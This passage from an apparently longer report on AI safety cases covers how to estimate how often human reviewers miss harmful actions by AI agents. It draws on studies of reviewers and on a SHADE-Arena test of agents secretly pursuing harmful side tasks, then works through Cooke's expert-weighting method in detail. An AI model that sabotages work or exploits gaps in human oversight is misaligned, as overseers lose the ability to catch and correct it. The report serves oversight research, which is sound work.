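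- Online participants with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). When a single AI adviser argued against the participant's initial view, participants were wrong 41.3% of the time. Among those with mainstream views the figure was 47.4%, so the adviser talked some people out of correct beliefs.
- Tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). When they saw only the AI model's answer and that answer was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Some would have erred anyway, but a control group with no AI suggestions did significantly better on these questions.
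- Radiologists checked mammograms after a first reader in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They missed cancers in 45 of 1,760 readings, including 13 cancers that an AI model had correctly flagged and they dismissed. The resulting 2.6% is not a miss rate, because the 1,760 include readings with no cancer to find.

The task closest to an auditor's comes from SHADE-Arena, a set of records of AI agents that may be secretly pursuing a harmful side task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that unaided online participants were wrong on 56.2% of these items. Taking the majority answer did not help, since it was wrong on 57.8%. This part of the test had only 64 items, and the participants were not security specialists. In the same project's data, people did much better on some other forms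 of deception.

Apart from the radiologists' 2.6%, none of these figures is close to 1%. This is partly because researchers choose questions hard enough to produce mistakes they can study, and mostly recruit people with no special training. These samples also could not have shown a rate as low as 1%. The figures are best read as a warning against assuming that an intelligent adult with a clear question and an AI model's argument will usually get the answer right.

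There is much less evidence about people reviewing AI-written code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had deliberate bugs. Labelling code as written with AI made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings, but giving its author a senior title raised them. Some participants left no comment on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. They did not report how many of the bugs the engineers found.

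*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) also used planted faults. A camera tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed the four faulty files. They looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers chose not to measure how many faults the participants caught, and told them so. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. Some abandoned their first choice when they learned that an AI model had written it, regardless of its merit. Such switching would tend to raise the false alarm rate, and would reduce misses only if the rejected code happened to be bad.

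Company records can supply an indirect measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares what programmers did in the week after the company accepted a change. After changes labelled as AI-written, the same programmer submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem mostly to have been busier. The paper's direct estimate of the difference between the two effects is 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but has little bearing on harmful flaws, since a flaw that nobody has noticed leads to no fix.

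Approval rates are easier to collect than any of this, but they reveal little about how often overseers miss harmful actions. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and if a company's users approve 95% of these requests, their oversight could be excellent or nonexistent. In the code example, with a false alarm rate of 5%, reviewers who miss 2% of harmful changes approve 94.9% of all changes, and reviewers who miss every harmful change approve 95.0%. Counts of reviewers' comments are not much more informative. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to possible defects.

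### What testing leaves to experts

A developer should still plant flaws. A few hundred varied flaws would be enough to expose a team that misses 10% of them, and a panel's opinion should not outweigh that result. Testing becomes impractical at lower error rates. To show that a team misses no more than 0.1% of flaws, the developer would need thousands of distinct ones, and keeping them rare would take decades of reviews. Someone then has to judge how far the true rate is likely to be below the limit established by testing.

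The safety case may need an estimate for conditions that don't exist yet, such as an agent still in training or a team that will have twice as many changes to read next year. AISI notes that people auditing automated AI research may often be unfamiliar with the code they are checking, and it calls for trials with human auditors. Trials with current agents would help, but future agents may have different flaws.

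Even a good test of the right team gives a miss rate that needs adjusting. Suppose reviewers miss 1% of planted flaws when half the changes contain one, and the developer wants the miss rate when flaws are rare. The radiologists missed 2.5 times as many cancers in their daily work as in the study session, and applying that ratio to the reviewers gives a miss rate of 2.5%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a laboratory baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold as targets fell from 50% to 1% of bags. Applying that ratio instead would give 4%.

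A third method builds on the finding that rarity changes how much evidence people demand. It assumes that the suspicion harmful changes raise in a reviewer follows a bell curve, and that the reviewer rejects any change above some threshold. Raising the threshold by about 0.65 standard deviations increases a 12% miss rate to 30%, as with the radiologists, and would increase a 1% miss rate to 4.7%.

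All three answers exceed the developer's limit, although the reviewers met it in the test. They also rely on data from people searching pictures, about 1% of which contained a target, whereas only one code change in 1,000 is harmful. An expert who knows the reviewers might give a higher figure because harmful changes are rarer than those targets, or a lower one because these engineers get little immediate feedback. The expert would then have to allow for real flaws being harder to spot than planted ones. The developer can combine the panel's distribution with any available test results, and can use measured error rates like those above to check the experts.

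## How the classical model scores and weights experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published the classical model in 1991. It weights experts by their scores on seed questions, whose true answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. A seed question might ask what share of planted cancers a hospital's radiologists missed in a past test. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and every target question.

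The experts agree to this procedure before they see its results. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call the outcome rational consensus. No expert has to adopt the combined distribution as their own belief, but one who rejects it should be able to name a scientific principle that the method broke. The paper lists four such principles: outsiders can check all the data and calculations, the experts' estimates are tested empirically, the scoring encourages honest answers, and nobody ranks the experts in advance.

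The test is needed because people find it hard to give percentiles. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on his training courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that "95%" may mean little more to an expert than "very likely".

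### Statistical accuracy

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. Cooke treats the expert as the statistical hypothesis that the true answers fall independently into these intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst tests this hypothesis by counting how many true answers fell into each interval.

Suppose a panel of three experts answers ten seed questions, each about how many errors some group of people made in 10,000 opportunities. One true answer is below expert A's 5th percentile, four are between the 5th and 50th, four are between the 50th and 95th, and one is above the 95th. For expert B the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers fall outside the ranges that B thought 90% likely to contain them. For expert C the counts are 0, 5, 5 and 0.

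Dividing the counts by ten gives each expert's observed shares, s. The relative information of s with respect to p measures how far the two differ:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an interval with no true answers adds nothing. I(s, p) is zero when the shares match the probabilities and grows as they move apart. For A it is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), which is 0.044. For B it is 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45), which is 0.75.

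The analyst multiplies this by 2N, where N is the number of seeds, and gets 0.89 for A and 15.0 for B. If the hypothesis is true and N is large, 2N × I(s, p) follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to one). Statistical accuracy is the p-value of this test:

Statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

An expert's calibration score is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would do at least as badly by chance. Expert A scores 0.83, B scores 0.0018 and C scores 0.55. The model is called classical because this resembles classical hypothesis testing, although Cooke uses the p-value to measure performance and does not formally reject any experts.

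A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten seeds, because an interval cannot contain 4.5 answers. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that a score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. The score drops quickly as the counts move away from the expected ones, and an expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 would get 0.10.

The test also detects bias. An expert whose 90% ranges contained all ten true answers, but whose medians were all too high, would score about 0.001. An expert whose ranges also contained every answer, but whose medians were all too low, would get the same score. For a developer setting a miss rate in a safety case, underestimates are much more dangerous than overestimates.

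Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same percentiles for ten seeds, except that four of the first expert's medians equalled the true answers. An answer equal to the median counts in the interval below it, so the first expert's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1, which gave a score of 0.39, while the second expert scored 0.83. They add that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten seeds, and suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. But the weights depend on the score itself, so the second expert would get about twice the weight of the first, even though the second expert's medians were slightly worse.

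Related seeds cause a more serious problem. If five of the ten seeds come from one unusually careless team, all five true answers may be higher than any reasonable expert would expect, and the test counts this as five separate failures. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, ran simulations in which up to 68% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. He also estimated that the 21 seeds in a study of political violence were equivalent to only about 11 independent ones, though that number depends on how one models the relationships between seeds.

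### Information

An expert can score well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide ranges, as C does. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with a background distribution that spreads probability evenly over a range of possible answers.

To set the range for a question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's own distribution has 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the probability in the four intervals, spread evenly within each. If rᵢ is the fraction of the range that interval i covers, the expert's information on that question is:

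Information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The information score is the average over all the seeds. An expert who spreads probability exactly as the background does scores zero, and one who puts 90% of it into a small part of the range scores high. The true answers affect the score only when they widen the range.

Error counts can differ by factors of ten or more, so the analyst in this example measures distances on a logarithmic scale, on which 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. Suppose that on one seed A gives percentiles of 10, 100 and 1,000, B gives 10, 32 and 100, and C gives 2, 100 and 4,600. Together the percentiles run from 2 to 4,600, and the extension widens this range to about 1 to 10,000. A's percentiles divide the range into quarters, so A's information is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25), or 0.37. B's is 0.96, because B's percentiles are closer together. C's is only 0.018,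 because C's percentiles almost fill the range.

For simplicity, suppose each expert's average score over the ten seeds equals their score on this one. C is then vaguer than real experts tend to be, since Hanea and Nane found scores between 0.25 and 3.81 among 322 experts in earlier studies. The comparison is rough because the range depends on every expert's answers, so the same percentiles would earn a different score on another panel.

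### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, as long as statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off, α:

Weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α; otherwise zero

The analyst divides each product by their total, so that the weights add up to one. With α low enough to include all three experts, the results are:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
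|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| 2N × relative information | 0.89 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 | 0.55 |
| Percentiles on one seed | 10, 100, 1,000 | 10, 32, 100 | 2, 100, 4,600 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.0017 | 0.010 |
| Weight | 96% | 0.5% | 3% |

B's information score is 2.6 times A's, but B's statistical accuracy is about 460 times lower. Cooke designed the product so that statistical accuracy outweighs information. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) calls information a "slow" function, which typically varies by a factor of less than three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude. Each time B halves the distance between percentiles on the logarithmic scale, B's information rises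 by only about 0.6. Even if B's statistical accuracy stayed the same, B would have to do this about 270 times to match A's product. Information therefore matters mainly between experts with similar statistical accuracy, like A and C.

Cooke and Goossens describe a panel on property rents that shows the same pattern in real data. The most informative of the five experts, a risk analyst with an information score of 1.54, had the lowest statistical accuracy, 0.00006. A portfolio manager with a statistical accuracy of 0.33 and an information score of 0.86 received all the weight.

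The cut-off is there to encourage honesty. Cooke proved that, with a cut-off, the weight is an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule, so over a large number of questions, experts maximize their expected weight by stating the percentiles they really believe. He scores the whole set of answers together because adding up scores for separate questions can miss obvious failures. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

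The theory does not fix the value of α. The analyst can set it at a conventional level such as 0.05, which would remove B and leave A with 97% of the weight and C with 3%, or can optimise it. Optimising it for this panel means trying three options: include everyone, drop B, or keep only A. Each option produces a combined distribution for every seed, which Cooke calls the decision maker. The analyst scores each decision maker on the seeds as though it were another expert and chooses the cut-off whose decision maker has the highest product of accuracy and information.

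Optimising often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight. Experts with zero weight may still matter, because their percentiles help to set the ranges. Hanea and Nane cite a study of ice sheets in which removing one such expert reduced the decision maker's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

An analyst could get a higher score by searching for the best set of weights, without any rule linking them to the experts' own scores. In the study of rents, a mixture of the first and third portfolio managers would have scored higher than the first alone. But this mixture would have given weight to the third manager, whose accuracy was 0.02, and none to the second, whose accuracy was 0.15. Cooke and Goossens rule out this method because an expert's influence would look haphazard, and experts might distort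 their answers to influence the result.

The best expert on a panel can still have low statistical accuracy. In the study of political violence that Calleo examined, all 15 experts had statistical accuracy below 0.001, yet optimisation gave one of them 98% of the weight. A developer who reported only the weights would conceal this, so a safety case should also report the statistical accuracy of the experts and of the decision maker.

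The weights described so far are global, so an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights replace the expert's average information score with their information score for each question. An expert who knows little about one target question can give a wider range and will then have less influence on it. This works only if experts can tell which questions they know less about. Cooke and Goossens say that analysts use global weights unless item weights do markedly better.

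### Averaging the distributions

For each target question, the decision maker is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x)

Here fₑ is expert e's probability density and wₑ is the expert's weight. The formula averages probabilities rather than percentiles.

Suppose the panel answers the question about code review, in which the developer's limit is 100 misses out of 10,000 harmful changes. A's percentiles are 50, 200 and 1,000, B's are 20, 45 and 100, and C's are 5, 100 and 3,000. B gives a 5% chance that the reviewers exceed the limit, and C gives a 50% chance. For A, 100 is halfway between 50 and 200 on the logarithmic scale, so the chance of a count below 100 is 5% plus half of 45%, or 27.5%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is 72.5%. With the weights in the table, the decision maker's probability is 71%. With equal weights, it would be 42.5%.

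Some analysts multiply the distributions instead, using a weighted geometric mean. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) points out that the result then gives zero probability to any value to which one expert gives zero. One overconfident expert could therefore rule out the high miss rates that a safety case most needs to consider. The ordinary average keeps them, though they can become very improbable if the experts who thought them possible have low weights.

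### Why error rates need a logarithmic scale

The analyst chooses the background distribution, and the choice can matter a great deal for error rates. On an ordinary scale, the distance from 1,000 to 4,600 misses is 40 times the distance from 10 to 100. If the analyst in the example had used an ordinary scale, with the range starting at zero because the number of missed flaws can't be negative, C's information score would have been 1.3 instead of 0.018, and A's would have been 1.9. C's weight would have risen from 3% to 32% with the same answers.

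An ordinary scale also favours experts who give low estimates. In a panel of two, one expert might give 10, 30 and 90 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the other 100, 300 and 900. Each thinks the true count is probably within a factor of three of their median. On a logarithmic scale, both have an information score of 0.57. On an ordinary scale, the first scores 2.2 and the second 0.16, so if they were equally accurate, the first would get 93% of the weight. A panel on overseer error should not give experts more influence just because they are optimistic.

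Cooke recommends a logarithmic background whenever people reason about the quantity in orders of magnitude. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use one when the answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude, though they acknowledge that no theory settles the choice. The answers in the example, from 2 to 4,600, span only about 3.4, which is below that threshold. Cooke's advice suits miss rates better, because the difference between 0.1% and 1% can decide whether a safety case succeeds but is very small on an ordinary scale. A careful analyst would calculate the weights both ways and report any large difference.

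Zero is also a problem, because it has no logarithm. An expert who thinks the reviewers may well miss nothing might give zero as the 5th percentile. Hanea and Nane say analysts usually correct impossible percentiles by adding or subtracting a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸. This is harmless on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it stretches the range by many orders of magnitude. If C had answered zero instead of 2 on every seed, this correction would have raised C's weight from 3% to 13%. The analyst can avoid this by agreeing on a sensible minimum with the experts beforehand, such as one miss in 10,000.

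The background also determines how probability is spread between an expert's percentiles. On an ordinary scale, 100 is only a third of the way from 50 to 200, so A's probability that the reviewers exceed the developer's limit would be 80% instead of 72.5%.

### Other ways to combine experts

**Equal weights.** The simplest alternative is to give each of n experts a weight of 1/n, which requires no seed questions. Cooke argues that this implicitly assumes that differences in the experts' performance are just noise. A supporter could accept that some experts are better than others but doubt that a short test can identify them. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. A difference as large as the one between A and B takes far fewer judgments to detect, and Cooke intends ten seed questions to reveal only gross differences.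 Many studies have tested whether performance weights give better results than equal weights.

The Delphi method dates from the early 1950s. Experts answer in rounds and see feedback from the group between them. They are often anonymous to one another and don't have to meet, so a senior colleague or a forceful speaker has less influence. The method assumes that experts will revise their answers because they have learned something, rather than to move closer to the majority. They still give their final answers individually, and someone has to combine those with a formula, according to a summary of O'Hagan's article on the blog Healthcare Economist.

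In the Sheffield method (SHELF), as Williams and colleagues describe it, the experts receive some training, then declare their interests and share their evidence. Each expert privately gives a minimum, maximum, median and quartiles. A facilitator fits a distribution to each set of answers and shows them all to the group. The experts discuss why they differ, then agree on a distribution that a rational impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. They check what it implies before accepting it.

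SHELF assumes that experts can recognise a good argument and that a facilitator can stop rank or personality from deciding the outcome. O'Hagan, who helped to develop it, warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones and that seeking agreement can make a group overconfident. But he also objects to mathematical methods, asking "Whose probability distribution is this?" He argues that a weighted average is nobody's belief, whereas the impartial observer's distribution at least describes what a reasonable person might think. Cooke replies that combining experts is closer to engineering than to mathematics, in the way that a bicycle obeys Newton's laws but its designer cannot derive the design from them and has to find out what works.

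**IDEA** stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give private estimates, discuss their reasoning and differences, and then give new private estimates, which the analyst combines with a formula. Discussion is meant to improve individual beliefs without requiring the group to negotiate a single answer. The analyst can weight experts equally or by their performance on seed questions, so IDEA can be combined with Cooke's scoring.

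Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no experiment large enough to establish which of the classical model, SHELF and IDEA works best. The usual advice for all three is to recruit between four and ten experts. Discussion would help a panel estimating code reviewers' error rates, because a security researcher may know of kinds of flaw that an engineer has never considered, and the engineer may know how rushed the reviews are. The panel could discuss the evidence first and still answer the seed questions separately, which would give an outside reviewer a record to inspect.

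## How accurate structured expert judgment has been

By 2006, analysts had run 45 contracted panels using the classical model. Cooke and Goossens collected the results at Delft in a public database, which contains about 67,000 probability distributions from 521 experts. The subjects include nuclear accidents, volcanoes, office rents and falls from ladders. Every panel answered seed questions, so anyone can check the experts' percentiles against the true answers.

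Most experts do badly on this check. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 panels held since 2006 and found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. If their percentiles had been right, only about one in twenty would have scored so low. A developer therefore has good reason to combine several experts' judgments rather than trust one expert. It is less clear whether to weight the experts equally or by their scores.

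### Results on the seeds that set the weights

For each of the 45 panels, Cooke and Goossens compared the combined score (statistical accuracy times information) of the performance-weighted distribution, the equal-weighted one and the best expert alone. Performance weights scored highest in 27 panels and tied with the best expert in the 15 where that expert had all the weight. The best expert scored highest in two panels and equal weights in one. Equal weights had a statistical accuracy of 0.05 or less in only seven panels, but usually gave much wider distributions.

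These results are in-sample, because the same seeds were used to set the weights and to test them. Such a test overstates the accuracy of any method that favors the experts who scored best. If ten people each guess ten coin tosses, the best of them will probably get seven or eight right, and an analyst who gave that person all the weight would seem to have found a skilled guesser. The same person would average five right on the next ten tosses. An out-of-sample test uses questions that were not used to set the weights.

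The ideal out-of-sample test would use the target questions themselves, but clients usually convene panels because nobody can observe those answers. The panel on office rents was an exception, because the actual rents were known a year later. Its 16 seeds were published rent indices for Dutch cities, and its 15 target questions were about the rents of buildings that an investment firm managed. Over all 31 questions, the performance-weighted distribution had a statistical accuracy of 0.82, against 0.005 for equal weights. This is encouraging, but it is only one panel, the 16 seeds had helped to set the weights, and they closely resembled the targets. The equal-weighted medians were also slightly closer to the true rents.

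### Results on seeds held back

Analysts who cannot observe the target answers can hold back some of the seeds instead. With ten seeds, the analyst uses eight to set the weights and scores the resulting distribution on the other two. The analyst repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and averages the scores. Statisticians call this cross-validation, and each group of eight seeds a training set.

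Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cross-validated performance weights on 33 panels held between 2006 and 2015, with about 80% of the seeds in each training set. Performance weights had a higher average combined score than equal weights in 26 of the panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur about once in 1,000 times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the analysis to 49 panels, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

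The advantage of performance weights over equal weights is much smaller out of sample than in sample. Across Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the combined score for performance weights was typically 3.4 times the score for equal weights when the analysts used the same seed questions to set and test the weights, and 1.4 times when they held some back for testing. In the larger set of 49 panels, the out-of-sample ratio was 1.6.

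All of this gain comes from narrower distributions. On the held-out seeds in the 49 panels, performance weights had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Their information score was considerably higher, and in the 33 panels it was about double, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. Cooke and colleagues consider the narrower ranges worth the lower accuracy, since 0.43 is not far below the 0.5 that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would average.

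For a safety case, the loss of accuracy may matter more than they suggest. A panel with ten seeds has only two test questions in each split, which makes the score very coarse. If both true answers fall inside the 90% range, the score is 0.94 when they lie on opposite sides of the median and 0.36 when they lie on the same side. A perfectly calibrated distribution would average 0.56. An average of 0.43 would be expected if the 90% ranges contained the truth about 75% of the time and the distribution had no other fault. The corresponding figure for equal weights is about 88%. These conversions are rough, because some panels had more than ten seeds and some of the errors will have been in the medians. But a developer who relies on the panel's 95th percentile to show that a miss rate is tolerable has reason to look at the equal-weighted distribution too.

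Cross-validation also tests combinations of experts that can differ from the one the client will use. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues formed 560 training sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. The final weights, set on all 16 seeds, may resemble those from few of the 560 sets. They acknowledge that the results support performance weighting as a method but cannot validate the weights of a particular panel.

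In Colson and Cooke's analysis, the ratio of the performance-weighted combined score to the equal-weighted one ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across panels. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seeds helped to predict this ratio. The best predictor was the statistical accuracy of the panel's best expert. Where that was above 0.05, performance weights typically scored 1.54 times as high as equal weights, and where it was lower, only 1.14 times. Performance weighting helps little when no expert on the panel is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might choose equal weights when performance weights do better than equal weights in-sample but worse on the seeds held back.

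### The dispute over cross-validation

The first attempts at cross-validation gave less favourable results. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen proposed removing one seed at a time, setting the weights from the rest and predicting the missing answer. In a preliminary test on 14 of the Delft panels, performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to 28 panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 panels.

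Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and he illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of tails then falls to 32%, and the analyst uses it to predict the removed toss, which was a tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 32%, so the prediction is always worse than it would have been with all ten tosses.

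The coin example also has a weakness, because it assumes exactly five heads and five tails. Over many samples, leaving out one toss gives a fair estimate of how well weights set on nine tosses predict a tenth. A poor result may therefore mean that the weights are unstable, which would be a real defect. Colson and Cooke report that removing one seed can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. They also point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those that Cooke and Goossens published for the same panels, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against the standard software.

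Larger splits avoid some of this instability. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 panels, and performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke corrected some minor errors in Eggstaff's program and ran it on their own 33 panels. Performance weights did better in 26 panels with 80% of the seeds in the training set, in 22 with half of them, and in 19 with a fifth, which is consistent with chance. Colson and Cooke argue that small training sets are a poor test because two or three questions are too few to identify the better experts. That is reasonable, but it also means that the method needs most of its ten or so seeds to set the weights.

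Another objection is that the combined score is the classical model's own measure of success. A method designed to maximise a score should do well on it, and a client may care about something else. Clemen suggested measuring how close the median comes to the true answer. Cooke thinks that an accurate median is a different goal from an accurate statement of uncertainty, and that distances in different units are hard to add up. Performance weights still do well on this measure. In Eggstaff's analysis, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of about 75 million out-of-sample predictions. Many of those predictions came from overlapping splits of the same panels, so the large number of them adds little to the evidence.

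Lin and Huang tried a third measure, the Brier score, which scores each probability separately and adds up the scores. Cooke rejects it because he objects in general to adding up separate scores. His objection is a fair defence of how he sets the weights, but a less convincing reason not to judge the results by an outside measure, since a method that really improves on a simple average should usually do better on several measures.

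Experts can also score well without knowing much. Cooke and Goossens describe traders who predicted the next day's opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange. The traders' combined distribution had a statistical accuracy of 0.95, but they predicted the level no better than a historical average did. A developer should compare an overseer panel's estimates with a simple baseline, such as the miss rates in past tests.

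The final objection is that seeds take time. Cooke and Goossens say that most studies took between one and three person-months, and they accept that leaving out the seeds would save some of that time. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the effort goes into wording clear questions, which any panel needs. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the resulting distribution is acceptably calibrated, so analysts who prefer equal weights may still want seeds, because they can't check calibration without them.

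Cooke is an author of all three of the main analyses, and his colleagues ran many of the panels. However, the data are public, and the critics used the same database. The evidence fairly clearly favours performance weights on Cooke's measure. It is less clear whether the gain is large enough to matter, especially to someone who would rather have a range that is too wide than too narrow.

### Whether experts really differ

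Performance weights make sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi test the opposite possibility, which they call the random expert hypothesis: experts' scores differ only by chance, for example because one expert was tired that day or had bad luck with the questions. They test it by randomly reassigning answers among the experts in each panel.

For a panel of 15 experts, the researchers created 15 imaginary ones. For each seed, the first imaginary expert got the percentiles of a randomly chosen real expert. The second got a random draw from the remaining answers, and so on until the last got whatever was left. The scrambled panel contained the same answers as the real one, but no imaginary expert had a consistent level of skill. The researchers scrambled each panel 1,000 times and compared the imaginary experts' scores with the real experts' scores.

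To see why scrambling should matter, suppose a panel consists of the well-calibrated expert A and the overconfident expert B from the scoring example, whose statistical accuracies of 0.83 and 0.0018 average 0.42. Scrambling gives each imaginary expert about half of each person's answers, so both typically have counts of two, three, three and two, and a score of 0.10. If the real experts had differed only by luck, scrambling would not have systematically changed the average.

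If the hypothesis were true, the real panel's average score should exceed 95% of the scrambled averages in two or three of the 49 panels. It did so in 20, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion times. The researchers estimate that the hypothesis may still hold in about a fifth of the panels. The evidence was stronger for unusually bad experts than for unusually good ones, which suggests that seeds are more useful for identifying experts whose percentiles are unreliable than for choosing between those who do well.

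Cooke and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that this refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. Experts may differ in skill even if ten questions identify the better ones too unreliably to be useful, and only the out-of-sample results test that. Related seed questions could also produce the same pattern. An expert with one mistaken belief about the property market could be wrong about all 16 rent indices and so look consistently unskilled. The test also doesn't establish that the differences carry over from seed questions to target questions, which critics such as Bolger and Rowe doubt.

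### What discussion and simple averaging achieve

A defence panel in Australia shows how much a developer could gain without weighting its experts. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues helped the Department of Defence estimate how many aircraft of a new type it would lose to causes such as bad weather or inexperienced crews (*Improving expert forecasts in reliability*). Australia had never flown the aircraft, so the experts had to adjust foreign records to local conditions. The twenty experts followed the IDEA procedure, answering 17 target questions and a set of seed questions before and after a workshop.

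Before the workshop, the median expert's 90% ranges contained the truth on only 5 of 14 seed questions, or 36%. The ranges from an equal-weighted average of the experts' distributions contained it on 13, or 93%. Averaging helped this much because the experts' ranges were too narrow but missed in different places, so combining them gave a wider range that usually included the truth. Neither years of experience nor the experts' ratings of their own knowledge had any clear relation to how well they did, though the sample was very small.

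Performance weights improved the result further. The performance-weighted 90% ranges also contained 13 of the 14 true answers, and were narrower. The combined score rose from 0.41 with equal weights to between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the type of performance weight. But Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, so part of this gain is probably not real.

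Discussion improved the calibration of eight of the nine experts whose answers the researchers could use. Their 90% ranges typically contained two or three more true answers than before, but six of the nine still had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. After the workshop, the combined score for equal weights rose to 0.49, while the scores for all the performance weights fell, two of them below the equal-weight score. Performance weighting may help less once the weaker experts have learned from the others.

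The researchers had to exclude 11 of the panel's 20 experts from the scoring. They had emailed the questions with links to the sources of the seed questions, and some experts opened the links, thinking they were background reading. Others already knew an answer. The researchers also describe writing the seed questions as a significant effort. They recommend equal weights as a first step that almost any organisation can take, and performance weights for decisions important enough to justify the work.

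Evidence from a much larger group points the same way. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used data from a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. About 150 participants used IDEA to estimate the probabilities of world events, holding their discussions online. In later years the organisers put the previous year's best forecasters in a separate group without telling them. That group did better than the others each year, but the researchers report that the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers applied Cooke's weights within the top group in one year, the forecasts improved slightly, but this too could be chance. The weights could add little there because the organisers had already removed most of the weaker forecasters.

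Most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion moved towards what happened, and participants who commented and shared more material had better scores. No control group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question. Active participants may also have been better informed to begin with. Participants who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate, so a panel on overseer error should not defer to its most confident member.

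### Estimates of small probabilities

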